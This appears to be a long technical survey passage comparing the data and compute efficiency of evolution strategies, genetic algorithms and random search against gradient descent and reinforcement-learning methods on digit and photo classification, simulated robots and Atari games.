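Running ES with hundreds of thousands of copies required too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues approximated it with ordinary gradient descent, adding random noise to the exact gradient. If the gradient has length 1 and the noise has length m at right angles to it, their sum has a correlation of 1/√(1 + m²) with the gradient. Setting m to √(1 − ρ²)/ρ therefore imitates an ES with correlation ρ. A correlation of 3.9% requires noise about 26 times as long as the gradient, and 20% requires noise about five times as long.

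The stand-in's learning curve almost coincided with that of the real ES with 10,000 copies. The two curves shared even small dips and peaks. Because their random noise was different, these fluctuations came from the choice of images in each batch. This is good evidence that, with noise as small as σ = 0.002, ES is gradient descent with a noisier gradient estimate.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the stand-in for 40,000 steps, 20 times at each noise level:

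| Method | Average accuracy | Spread between runs (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99.11% | 0.10% |
| Stand-in for ES, 4% correlation | 98.39% | 0.13% |
| Stand-in for ES, 20% correlation | 98.99% | 0.11% |

They concluded that a correlation of about 20% makes ES equivalent to gradient descent, which is slightly generous. The gap of 0.12 points is about the size of the spread between single runs, but with 20 runs on each side it is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real. It is also small, about a dozen test images out of 10,000. To find the population that gives a 20% correlation, they held the weights fixed and added copies until the estimate was good enough, which took 274,000 copies. At that population, R is about 90,000 per step. This is a prediction, and nobody ran ES that way for 40,000 steps.

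The row for 4% suggests that the computation ES needs grows quickly with the target accuracy. After 40,000 steps, the stand-in was still below the 98.69% that gradient descent reached after 2,000. To reach 98.39%, ES with 10,000 copies would then need at least 20 times as many images as gradient descent and about 67,000 times as much computation. But the learning rate stayed fixed throughout, and noisy directions usually need smaller steps late in training, so a better-tuned ES might close part of this gap.

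### Reaching 99%

The first of two changes that improved the real ES was to score every copy on its own random images instead of a shared batch. With 10,000 copies, this raised accuracy after 2,000 steps from 96.99% to 97.44% and made the learning curve smoother than that of gradient descent. The number of fitness evaluations stayed the same, but each step now used 500,000 image draws instead of 50, more than eight times the size of the training set, so R in images is no longer 1. This hardly matters here, because ES could reuse images already at hand, but it would matter for a task where every example is hard to obtain.

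Zhang and colleagues' second change was to use a smaller network, with 28,938 weights. With 10,000 copies, it stalled at around 98.7% accuracy, even when they doubled the training to 20,000 steps. With 50,000 copies, more than one per weight, it reached 99%, which they believed was the best result for any evolutionary method up to then. They still considered ES a poor choice for supervised learning, but thought the result mattered for reinforcement learning, where the gradient is unreliable.

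### Harder images

Lenc, Elsen and colleagues (*Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods*, 2019) repeated the comparison with larger populations and added CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Unlike OpenAI-ES, their evolution strategy also adapts the size of the noise for each weight. The table combines their results with Zhang and colleagues' first result. R is the ratio of network runs per step, counting a gradient step as three runs and assuming equal batch sizes.

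| Task and steps | Weights | Copies per step | Evolution strategy | Gradient descent | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2,000 (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,274,634 | 10,000 | 96.99% | 98.69% | 3,300 |
| Digits, 10,000 | 28,938 | 10,000 | 99.13% | 99.04% | 3,300 |
| Digits, 10,000 | about 3 million | 50,000 | 98.81% | 99.33% | 17,000 |
| Photographs, 20,000 | 358,629 | 100,000 | 88.17% | 88.70% | 33,000 |
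| Photographs, 20,000 | 358,629 | 200,000 | 89.48% | 88.70% | 67,000 |
| Photographs, 20,000 | 895,973 | 200,000 | 89.08% | 88.79% | 67,000 |

The small digit network matched gradient descent with 10,000 copies, whereas Zhang and colleagues had needed 50,000 to reach 99%. The large network reached 98.74% with 10,000 copies in 10,000 steps, better than the stand-in had predicted for 40,000 copies. Some of the predicted gap therefore seems to have come from settings and training details. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to reach 98.69% on a network of about that size, which puts R near 17,000 instead of 67,000.

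The photographs took much more, with between 100,000 and 200,000 copies per step needed to match gradient descent at 20,000 steps, an R of several tens of thousands. In their tuning experiments, Lenc and colleagues report about 20 seconds per step for 20,000 copies on 50 GPUs. At that rate, 20,000 steps with 200,000 copies would take the 50 GPUs about 46 days. Lenc and colleagues call training ordinary weights this way possible but computationally impractical.

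The match overstates how well ES compares with gradient descent. Both methods used the same networks and the same number of steps, but 20,000 steps is a short run for gradient descent on these photographs. After 80,000 steps, gradient descent reached 91.7% on the smaller network and 92.0% on the larger one, and there is no ES result for that length. ES also used more images per step, because each worker machine scored its copies on its own batch of 256.

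Enlarging the network lowered ES's accuracy on digits but had little effect on photographs. On digits with only 1,000 copies, accuracy fell from 98.57% with 28,938 weights to 96.54% with about three million, while gradient descent did better on the larger network. On photographs, a network with two and a half times as many weights did about as well as the smaller one at every population size. This fits the idea that the number of directions that matter determines how many evaluations ES needs, if most of the extra weights in the photograph network added no such directions. But the digit results show that extra weights are not always harmless.

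Lenc and colleagues also found that the trick of giving every copy its own images, which helps on digits, fails on the photographs. There all the copies in one worker had to share a batch, or else the differences between images drowned the differences between copies. (The bounds in the previous section point the same way.)

### Training from scratch without backpropagation

The more recent attempts mostly concern networks that backpropagation cannot handle directly. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model whose weights are all integers from −127 to 127 and whose only nonlinearity is clipping values at the ends of that range. The method, EGGROLL, is an evolution strategy whose noise has a compact form that lets a GPU test very many perturbed copies of the model at once. The model has about 4.9 million weights and learned to predict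 the next character of text from batches of 16 sequences, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576.

With the largest population, the evolved model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained by backpropagation with the same batch size. Lower is better, and uniform guessing would give 8. Neither result is good, since an ordinary file compressor usually gets English text down to about 3. The evolved model used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer.

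This result doesn't show that evolution beats backpropagation. The two models have different architectures. The baseline's training method is listed as SGD (plain gradient descent on batches), whereas most people train transformers with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight and usually works much better on them. The batch of 16 also puts gradient descent at a disadvantage, since it could make use of more data, while ES had a million copies to average over. Sarkar and colleagues make the narrower claim that ES can turn extra computation into a better model when data is scarce, and the fixed batch makes sense for that claim.

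The gap is larger in network runs than the factor of 180 in GPU-hours. Each copy reads one sequence, so the largest population makes about a million runs per update, while backpropagation needs the equivalent of about 48, a ratio of roughly 22,000. The ratio in GPU-hours is probably much smaller because a GPU working on 16 sequences is mostly idle, while a million copies keep it busy, and because it multiplies small integers faster than floating-point numbers. R is about a hundred times more favourable to evolution here when measured in GPU-hours than in network runs.

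Batch size still matters at these population sizes. In further tests, Sarkar and colleagues found that a population of N copies needs a batch of at least about N/4,096 sequences to get close to its best result. For the largest population that is 256 sequences, sixteen times the batch in the main experiment. With a batch of four, quadrupling the population from 262,144 to 1,048,576 made almost no difference.

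*EA4LLM* (2025) also describes pretraining a language model with a plain evolution strategy, using the log-likelihood of the text as the fitness. Its algorithm omits mirrored pairs. This does not reduce the number of runs per copy, and the constant part of the score adds noise again unless another step removes it.

Spiking neural networks are a clearer case of a missing gradient. Their neurons, modeled on biological ones, add up input over time and emit a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The output jumps at the threshold and is flat elsewhere, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation yields no useful gradient. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient, which replaces the jump with a smooth curve during the backward pass only.

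In *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*, Patankar and Gowda (2026) compared EGGROLL with surrogate gradients, which are approximate, on a version of the digit images recorded by a motion-sensitive camera. Both methods trained the same two-layer architecture, with about 149,000 weights. Averaged over three runs, EGGROLL reached 79.21% accuracy and the surrogate gradient 94.03%. Patankar and Gowda attributed the gap to ES having only 100 generations. The experiment doesn't give an efficiency ratio because the two methods stopped at such different accuracies.

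They also report that EGGROLL took 5.8 seconds per generation against 31.7 for the surrogate method, which they call significantly slower. This comparison looks unfair. On the same batch, the surrogate method would do about as much work as running the network three times, while a generation of ES runs the network once for every copy. The 31.7 seconds probably cover many batches, perhaps a full pass through the training images.

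### Leaving the weights to gradient descent

Evolution takes much less computation when it only has to optimize the part of a network that has no gradient. Lenc and colleagues used it to choose which weights of a network to delete, a yes-or-no choice for each weight, while gradient descent trained the remaining weights. At every step, the method draws several random masks that each set some weights to zero, scores the masked networks, and uses the scores to update the probability of keeping each weight.

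On the smaller photograph network with half its weights deleted, two masks per step gave 87.33% accuracy after 20,000 steps, and 200 masks gave 88.72%. When ES alone trained the weights of the same network, it reached 80.03% with 10,000 copies. Lenc and colleagues suspect that choosing masks is easy because such networks already tolerate losing weights at random.

If so, the search may not be contributing much. A control experiment tested this by fixing the mask probabilities at the start and letting only gradient descent learn, with 90% of the weights deleted by the end. On the smaller network, learned masks gave around 80% and fixed ones between 64% and 71%. On a network with 7.8 million weights, both gave 90% to 92%, so the evolutionary part added almost nothing when the network had more weights than it needed.

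The paper also compares the evolutionary method with pruning, which trains the full network and gradually deletes the smallest weights. Both methods trained for 80,000 steps with similar schedules, so the accuracy comparison is fair. With 80% of the weights deleted, pruning was more accurate on the smaller network (88.02% against 84.98%) and about equally accurate on the largest (92.64% against 92.87%). The evolutionary method, with nine masks per step, ran about nine times slower than pruning on the smaller network and about sixteen times slower on the largest. Its advantage is that the network never has to be dense, so it can train sparse networks whose dense versions would not fit in memory.

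The algorithm in Morse (2019), *Training Neural Networks Through the Integration of Evolution and Gradient Descent*, first evolves a collection of image-feature detectors without using labels, rewarding a candidate for responding to the images differently from the others. Gradient descent then starts from these detectors instead of from random weights. Morse reports better accuracy than gradient descent alone, including on a set of photographs with few labels and many unlabelled images. Evolution saves labelled data here but adds computation, so R would be below 1 when measured in labelled data and above 1 when measured in computation. However, gradient descent from random weights cannot use the unlabelled images, and a gradient-based method that also learns from them would be a stronger baseline.

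## Reinforcement learning: evolution strategies against policy gradients and value learning

In reinforcement learning, gradient methods lack the exact gradient that made them so sample-efficient on images, and must learn from trial and error much as evolution strategies do. The efficiency ratio R was in the thousands on digit images, but it is between 0.3 and 8, counted in environment steps, in the best-known comparison on simulated robots. On many Atari games, R is above 2,500 when evolution strategies are compared with a gradient method designed to use little data.

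### The 2017 results

The low ratios come from Salimans and colleagues, who tested OpenAI-ES on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the policy sets the forces at the joints of a simulated body. They compared it with a carefully tuned version of TRPO, trained for 5 million steps. Both methods trained the same small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The table gives R in environment steps at four points along TRPO's learning progress, with the ES learning curves averaged over six runs.

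| Task | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRPO's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 2,386 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.05 | 6.94 | 3,403 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.23 | 9,104 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1,000 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 8.02 | 7.88 | 3,830 |

ES needed fewer steps than TRPO, or only slightly more, on four of the six tasks. On Hopper and Walker2d, the two that Salimans and colleagues call hard, ES started well but then fell far behind.

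ES seems to have learned quickly to stand on Hopper and Walker2d, then had trouble learning to walk. Both tasks give a bonus of one point for every step the body stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a body that stands still throughout earns about 1,000. The 25% marks are close to that, at 877 for Hopper and 958 for Walker2d. ES reached them in about half as many steps as TRPO. But doubling its score took ES ten times as many steps in total as reaching the mark on Hopper, and twenty times as many on Walker2d, while TRPO needed less than 50% more. This explanation is only a guess from the scores, but a later experiment, described below, found ES robots doing exactly this.

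On Atari, the near-tie with A3C (23 games won and 28 lost) hides very uneven results:

| Game | OpenAI-ES | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 11,200 | 106 |
| Venture | 760 | 19 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 552 |
| Q*bert | 148 | 13,752 |

On Q*bert, ES finished slightly below the random-play score of about 166. A ratio of 3 in frames is therefore a fair summary of the 51 games together, but it predicts the result on any single game poorly.

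Salimans and colleagues reported that ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data as the gradient methods, partly offset by a threefold saving in computation for the same data. The 3 comes from the Atari budgets (1 billion divided by 320 million is 3.1), and the 10 is a rounded-up maximum for the MuJoCo tasks. Because ES needs no backpropagation or value function, it can use 3 times the data with about the same computation as the gradient method, but 10 times the data takes about 3.3 times the computation. The machine times they gave in OpenAI's announcement of the work are consistent with this. A3C used 768 core-hours (32 cores for a day) on each Atari game and ES used 720, while on the humanoid A3C used 320 and ES used 240.

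The saving is probably smaller on tasks like Walker2d. The policy network there has only about 5,700 weights, and simulating the body may well take more computation than running the network, even with a backward pass.

### Why the gap is smaller than on images

In their announcement, Salimans and colleagues reported that ES could be up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation on digit images. They expected ES to compete only where the gradient has to be estimated by sampling.

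Both methods then learn by adding noise and looking at what happens to the reward, and they differ in where the noise goes. A policy gradient method adds it to the actions. The simplest version plays an episode of T steps and multiplies the total reward R(a) by the direction in weight space that makes the chosen actions more likely:

policy gradient estimate = R(a) · Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ)

ES adds its noise to the weights once, before the episode starts, and multiplies the total reward by that noise:

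ES estimate = R(a) · ε/σ

In a hard task, any single action has little correlation with the total reward. The variance of each gradient estimate is then roughly the variance of the reward times the variance of the factor that multiplies it. For the policy gradient, that factor is a sum of T uncorrelated terms, one per time step, so its variance grows about in proportion to T. For ES, the factor doesn't depend on episode length. If an episode gets four times as long and the variance of the reward stays the same, the policy gradient needs about four times as many episodes for an equally good estimate, while ES needs no more than before.

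In practice, policy gradient methods shorten T in two ways. One is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount of 1% per step, a reward 100 steps after an action counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps later counts for less than 1%. The other is a learned value function, which replaces much of the random remainder of the episode with a prediction of the reward still to come. These methods introduce errors when an action's effects last longer than the discount allows for or when the value function predicts them badly. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend ES for tasks with long episodes, actions with long-lasting effects and no good value estimates.

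The argument leaves out the number of weights, which sets the size of the ES factor. We can compare the methods roughly by counting the random numbers each draws per episode. On Walker2d, a policy gradient method draws one for each of six joints at each of up to 1,000 steps, or up to 6,000. ES draws one for each of about 5,700 weights. Each method then has to estimate which of its random numbers helped, so with such similar counts it is unsurprising that R is within a factor of ten of 1. A humanoid has 17 joints, which gives up to 17,000 numbers, but the ES network there has about 167,000 weights. That fits Lehman and colleagues' judgement that TRPO was more sample-efficient than ES on the humanoid.

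The small networks therefore explain part of the difference from digit images, where the main network had over three million weights. They can't explain all of it, because the Atari networks are far larger than the robot networks and ES still came within a factor of about three of gradient-based methods in the number of frames used. Presumably most directions in the Atari networks' weight space have little effect on play.

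#### Frame-skip

Atari agents usually choose an action once every few frames and repeat it in between, and the number of frames per decision is called the frame-skip. Policy gradient methods are sensitive to this setting. Deciding on every frame instead of every fourth makes T, the number of decisions per episode, four times as large, while a very high frame-skip leaves the agent unable to react in time. Salimans and colleagues trained ES on Pong with frame-skips of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all four learning curves looked alike, levelling off after about 100 weight updates. A frame-skip of 1 still required more computation, because the agent runs its network four times as often as with a frame-skip of 4.

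#### Sparse rewards

ES uses only the total reward of an episode, so it doesn't matter when the points arrive. But some perturbed copy of the network has to earn points for ES to learn. That rarely happens in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must fetch a key before scoring. Random actions occasionally reach the key, but a network with random weights almost never does, and ES scored 0. A3C and DQN, which explore with random actions, didn't solve the game either, scoring only 53 and 50.

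Perturbing the weights can also help exploration, because a perturbed network behaves consistently for a whole episode, whereas random actions mostly cancel out. On the humanoid task, ES found gaits such as walking sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with TRPO. Better exploration may also explain why ES scored 760 on Venture, compared with 19 for A3C.

### The reward function favours one side

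*Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2019) compared OpenAI-ES with PPO, a policy gradient method related to TRPO. The study used five walking robots in PyBullet, a free alternative to MuJoCo, and gave both methods 50 million steps. PyBullet's standard reward is the robot's speed towards its target plus a bonus for staying upright, minus penalties for effort and strained joints.

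With this reward, ES scored higher than PPO on every robot except the humanoid. But the ES robots hardly moved forward. In most runs, the four simpler ones learned to stand still, which earned the bonus and avoided the penalties. The humanoid moved in place to delay falling. The PPO robots walked much better, despite scoring lower on the four simpler bodies.

Pagliuca and colleagues then wrote new rewards for ES. Rewarding speed alone was enough for the hopper and the two-legged walker. The half-cheetah also needed a penalty for pushing joints to their limits, and the four-legged ant needed an upright bonus of 0.01 and a small penalty for effort. The humanoid needed six components, because otherwise it exploited the simulator by straining its joints against their limits to launch itself forwards. With these rewards, the evolved robots walked. PPO, trained on the same rewards, did much worse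 than before on every robot except the humanoid.

They suspect that noise in the actions is the cause. A robot trained with PPO moves partly at random, so it falls over unless it first learns to stay upright, and a large bonus for staying upright rewards this. A robot trained with ES moves almost deterministically and can learn to walk directly, but the same bonus can lead it to learn only to stand. They conclude that a fair comparison needs a reward suited to each method, and that earlier comparisons with a single reward were biased.

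The ratios of 7 and 8 for Hopper and Walker2d come from runs in which ES trained on rewards with an upright bonus. ES might have done better with different rewards. But finding a good reward by trial and error also takes environment steps, which published step counts for either method leave out.

The same paper supports two points from the theory. With the total number of steps held fixed, populations from 40 to 200 did about equally well on four of the five robots, as one would expect if a larger population mostly saves elapsed time. The exception was the humanoid, which scored 1,867 with a population of 500 and less than 200 with any smaller one.

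Pagliuca and colleagues also compared OpenAI-ES with CMA-ES and two natural evolution strategies. Their MuJoCo networks for HalfCheetah and Walker2d had only 1,206 weights, few enough for CMA-ES to use its full covariance matrix. OpenAI-ES still scored higher, with 6,557 against 3,006 for CMA-ES on HalfCheetah and 5,087 against 3,216 on Walker2d. All four methods did about equally well on Hopper and Swimmer. Pagliuca and colleagues attribute the advantage of OpenAI-ES to its Adam optimizer, which turns the gradient estimate into a step and kept the weights small. The average weight in the HalfCheetah networks was about 0.19 for OpenAI-ES and 4.3 for CMA-ES.

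On Atari, the particular algorithm seems to matter less. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found in *Back to Basics* that a very basic evolution strategy could match or outperform OpenAI-ES. Genetic algorithms and plain random search have also been competitive on some of these benchmarks.

### Opponents that reuse their data

TRPO, PPO and A3C also use data inefficiently. They are on-policy methods, which learn from actions the current policy has just taken and then discard the data. Off-policy methods store every step in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, so they can learn from actions taken by any earlier version of the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) attributes the lower data needs of off-policy methods to this reuse.

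Off-policy actor-critic methods, the usual kind for robots, train two networks. The critic learns from the stored steps to predict the future reward of taking a given action in a given situation, and the actor chooses the actions. Since the critic is a network, backpropagation can run from its prediction through the action into the actor's weights. This gives an exact gradient of the critic's prediction, but not of the true reward.

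ES learns much less from an episode than value learning does. An episode of a thousand steps gives the critic a thousand separate examples, but gives ES only one score for one setting of the weights. After the next update, that score applies to a point some distance from the current weights, and the standard algorithm discards it. *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (Sigaud and Stulp, 2018) describes importance mixing, which reuses old evaluations where the old and new sampling distributions overlap. It made evolution strategies much more sample-efficient, but not enough to compete with deep reinforcement learning.

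*A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Raisbeck and Lee, 2022) goes further and uses old scores even without overlap. The distance and direction from the current weights to a copy made several updates ago are known, so the difference between their scores gives a slope along that direction. The old copies all lie somewhat towards where the search came from, which biases the estimate. Allen and colleagues suggest that this bias may act like momentum if the recent updates were good.

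Their method also addresses a problem that affects scores in OpenAI-ES. Salimans and colleagues cut episodes off at a limit, such as twice the average length, so that a few long ones would not hold up all the machines. Allen and colleagues point out that this loses information mainly from long episodes, which in many tasks are the successful ones.

#### Robots

The table compares the MuJoCo scores of OpenAI-ES with those of two off-policy methods, MR.Q and OFENet+TD3. Both methods also train the network to predict what happens next, which helps it learn useful features. Their scores come from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*.

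| Task | ES, Salimans and colleagues | ES, Pagliuca and colleagues, 50 million steps | MR.Q | OFENet+TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,386 after 2.9 million steps | 6,557 | 13,823 | 13,548 |
| Hopper | 3,403 after 31.6 million steps | 3,284 | 2,699 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,830 after 37.9 million steps | 5,087 | 5,431 | 6,009 |

Off-policy methods commonly train for one million steps on these tasks, as they do in the comparisons in *FlashSAC* (2026), which give PPO four million. If Liu and colleagues also used one million steps, ES used 50 times as many on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah. It scored slightly lower on Walker2d and half as high on HalfCheetah, so R in steps would be above 50 on both. On Hopper, ES ended higher, and Salimans and colleagues' curve passed a score of 2,561 after 9.6 million steps, so R would be roughly 10. These ratios are rough because the 2026 scores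 come from a later version of the tasks, with some changes to the rewards.

#### Atari in two hours of play

Atari 100k is the clearest measure of how much gradient methods have improved. The benchmark gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is 400,000 frames or about two hours of human play. At the rate Such and colleagues' Atari runs used frames, this budget would allow between 140 and 730 fitness evaluations, less than one generation of their genetic algorithm.

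Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested MeanQ-BBF on this benchmark. MeanQ-BBF is a Q-learning method that trains five large networks and averages their predictions. Of the 26 games, 21 have usable ES scores from Salimans and colleagues. MeanQ-BBF scored higher than ES on 15 of these, with 2,500 times fewer frames. ES scored higher on Freeway, Kangaroo, Krull, Pong, Private Eye and Up'n Down. BBF, the single-network method that MeanQ-BBF extends, scored higher than ES on 13 of the 21.

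The next table scores the methods on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The medians are calculated from the published scores on the 21 games, normalized using the random and human scores that Feigenbaum and colleagues list.

| Method | Frames per game | Median score against a human |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES (2017) | 1 billion | 45% |
| A3C (2016) | 320 million | 102% |
| MeanQ-BBF (2026) | 400,000 | 82% |

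For the 15 games that MeanQ-BBF won, R in frames is above 2,500, since ES had not reached the same score after a billion frames. R cannot be calculated for the other six, because ES may have passed MeanQ-BBF's score long before its last frame. ES used about 3 times as many frames as A3C, which used 800 times as many as MeanQ-BBF for a somewhat better median. Most of the 2,500-fold gap therefore comes from progress in gradient methods between 2016 and 2026, and nobody seems to have put comparable effort into reducing the frames that evolution strategies need.

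The ratio may overstate the gradient methods' advantage for several reasons. The benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory, and ES did a little worse against A3C on these 21 games (8 wins) than on the full set of 51. Researchers have also refined their methods on the same 26 games for years, and the 400,000 frames don't include the ones used for that work. Salimans and colleagues used the same settings for all their Atari games. The final test conditions also differed.

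Model-based agents do about as well as model-free ones on a similar budget. They learn to predict how the game will respond to each action and practise on the predictions. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists mean scores over all 26 games of 112% for DreamerV3, 134% for EMERALD (the agent it introduces) and 146% for DIAMOND. The mean for ES over the 21 shared games is also 146%, which again gives an R of around 2,500 in frames. The mean overstates typical performance here because a few easy games, such as Krull and Boxing, raise it a lot. The median for ES is less than a third of its mean.

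#### Frames saved at the price of computation

R looks very different when we count FLOP instead of frames. BBF, as Feigenbaum and colleagues ran it, has about 39 million weights and makes two gradient updates per environment step, or 200,000 in total. If each update uses 32 stored steps, a common choice, BBF trains on 6.4 million examples. Including backward passes and the extra forward passes that compute its learning targets, it makes tens of millions of network passes. ES makes about 250 million if it chooses an action every four frames, which is perhaps ten times as many, but its network is far smaller. ES may well use less total computation than BBF, so an R of 2,500 in frames is compatible with an R below 1 in FLOP.

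MeanQ-BBF goes further in trading computation for frames. It used about 8 times as many GPU-hours as BBF and raised the benchmark's usual summary score, the average of the middle half of all results, from 0.84 to 0.96 on the human scale. A single network widened to about the same total size took 14 times as many GPU-hours and scored only 0.72. Gradient methods can use more computation to save frames, but near the frontier they need a lot more of it. The exchange is clearly worthwhile for a physical robot. It matters less for a simulator that takes almost no computation to run, and it does not help an estimate that counts only FLOP, such as the evolution anchor.

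### Hybrids

A gradient method can learn from the large part of each episode that evolution leaves unused. Shauharda Khadka and Kagan Tumer combined the two approaches in 2018 in a method they called evolutionary reinforcement learning. A population of policies plays episodes and evolves according to the scores, while every step goes into a replay buffer. An off-policy actor-critic learns from the buffer, and its actor periodically joins the population as a candidate. Selection spreads the actor's weights through the population when it is ahead and drops it when it is stuck, while the other policies keep exploring.

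*Maximum Mutation Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Control* (2020) combines an evolution strategy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy method. The hybrid, ESAC, makes fewer gradient updates as training goes on and relies more on selection and crossover. Averaged over five runs per task, it had higher returns than SAC, PPO, ES and TD3, another off-policy method, on 10 of 15 control tasks. It also uses somewhat less computation than SAC because it does less backpropagation.

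These results are weaker evidence for evolution than they look, because a population also provides more varied experience in the buffer, several policies to choose from at the end, and some protection against a run that goes wrong. A gradient method with an ensemble can get some of these benefits, as MeanQ-BBF does, and comparing a hybrid with a single SAC learner doesn't separate them from the effect of selection. A better control would be a population of gradient learners that share a buffer and never evolve.

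## Genetic algorithms and random search

OpenAI-ES uses the score of every perturbed copy of the network it tests, because even a low score is evidence about which way to move the weights. A genetic algorithm (GA) builds only on the highest-scoring networks and discards the scores of the rest. On Atari games, a very simple GA still did about as well as the gradient methods of its time, although a search that discards this information should need more trials.

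### One generation

For Atari, the GA of Such and colleagues uses 1,000 networks with over four million weights each. It tests each network on one game of at most 20,000 frames. The top 20 become parents, and each child is a copy of a parent with noise of standard deviation 0.002 added to every weight. The algorithm treats all 20 parents the same, regardless of their rank or score.

Storing 1,000 networks of this size, or sending them between machines, would be slow, so Such and colleagues store each one as a list of random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same noise. A child is its parent plus noise, so its list is the parent's list plus one seed. Each seed takes 28 bits. After 300 generations the list takes about a kilobyte, whereas four million weights at four bytes each take 16 megabytes. This method compressed the final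 Atari networks by a factor of 8,000 to 50,000. It works only for networks that this kind of GA produced, and rebuilding one requires replaying all its mutations.

### Thirteen Atari games

Such and colleagues chose five games on which OpenAI-ES had done well, four on which it had done badly, and four more by taking games in alphabetical order. They ran the GA five times on each, for a billion frames per run. They also used about the same number of frames to test random search, which draws networks with random weights and keeps the best one. Higher scores are better, including on Skiing, where all scores are negative.

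| Game | DQN | A3C | OpenAI-ES | Random search | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 978 | 264 | 112 | 143 | 263 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 4,475 | 1,562 | 1,307 | 1,661 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
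| Gravitar | 473 | 304 | 805 | 431 | 476 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 |

The GA beat each of DQN, A3C and OpenAI-ES on 6 of the 13 games. After six billion frames, it beat DQN and A3C on 7 games each and OpenAI-ES on 8. Such and colleagues count about 250 million network operations for the GA and 1.25 billion for DQN, which also needs backward passes. R against DQN is therefore about 0.2 when measured in computation, although it is 5 when measured in frames.

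The comparison is inexact. The A3C scores come from games started at positions taken from human play, which test generalisation more than the random starts used for the other methods. Such and colleagues also chose the GA's settings from 36 candidates by testing them on six of the 13 games.

These scores took surprisingly few fitness evaluations. The paper's main text gives between 348 and 1,834 generations per run, apparently for a billion frames, but the caption of the table with these counts gives six billion. The caption is probably right, since at a billion frames an average game of Gravitar would have lasted about seven seconds. If so, a billion frames is only about 60 to 300 generations, or 60,000 to 300,000 evaluations excluding replays. That is far fewer than the network's four million weights, so the search can't have found a useful direction for each weight.

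The GA needed almost no search on some games. Its first generation consists of random networks, and the best of them already beat DQN's final score on Skiing and Venture, and A3C's on five games. Random search beat A3C on six games and DQN and ES on three each. One random network played Frostbite well enough to complete a sequence of 17 jumps across moving ice floes, build an igloo and go inside. It scored 3,620 in that episode and a median of 3,170 over 200 new starts, against 797 for DQN. The GA still outscored random search on all 13 games, and the difference was significant on nine, so selection helped.

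### What it means when random search does well

If a fraction p of random networks reaches some score, random search needs about 1/p trials to find one of them, whether the networks have a hundred weights or four million. The dimension penalty does not apply because random search never estimates a direction.

On a game like Frostbite, R therefore mostly reflects how many random networks happen to play well and how badly the gradient method did. It predicts little about a task such as Montezuma's Revenge, where random networks almost never score. A good result for random search can mean that a game is easy, but it can also mean that the other methods have a particular weakness. In Skiing, the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run, which is difficult for methods that have to assign credit to single actions. On Enduro and Seaquest, random search got less than a tenth of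 DQN's score. Random guessing takes so little compute that it can be run on every benchmark before anyone draws conclusions from it, and *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) develops this into a method.

The robot benchmarks had a similar problem. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, replaced the neural network with a linear policy, in which each joint's force is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. For Walker2d, this reduced the number of weights from about 5,700 to 102.

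The basic random search behind augmented random search (ARS) is essentially an evolution strategy. Rather than guessing whole sets of weights, it tests two copies of the current weights for each random direction, one shifted along the direction and one shifted the opposite way, and uses their scores to update the weights. ARS adds three refinements: it rescales the sensor readings to comparable sizes, divides each step by the spread of the scores, and ignores directions in which neither copy did well.

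The table compares ARS with a natural policy gradient method that also trained linear policies, so the policies have the same number of weights. R is in episodes.

| Task | Target score | ARS, episodes | Policy gradient, episodes | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 427 | 1,450 | 0.29 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 0.14 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 0.15 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 0.65 |
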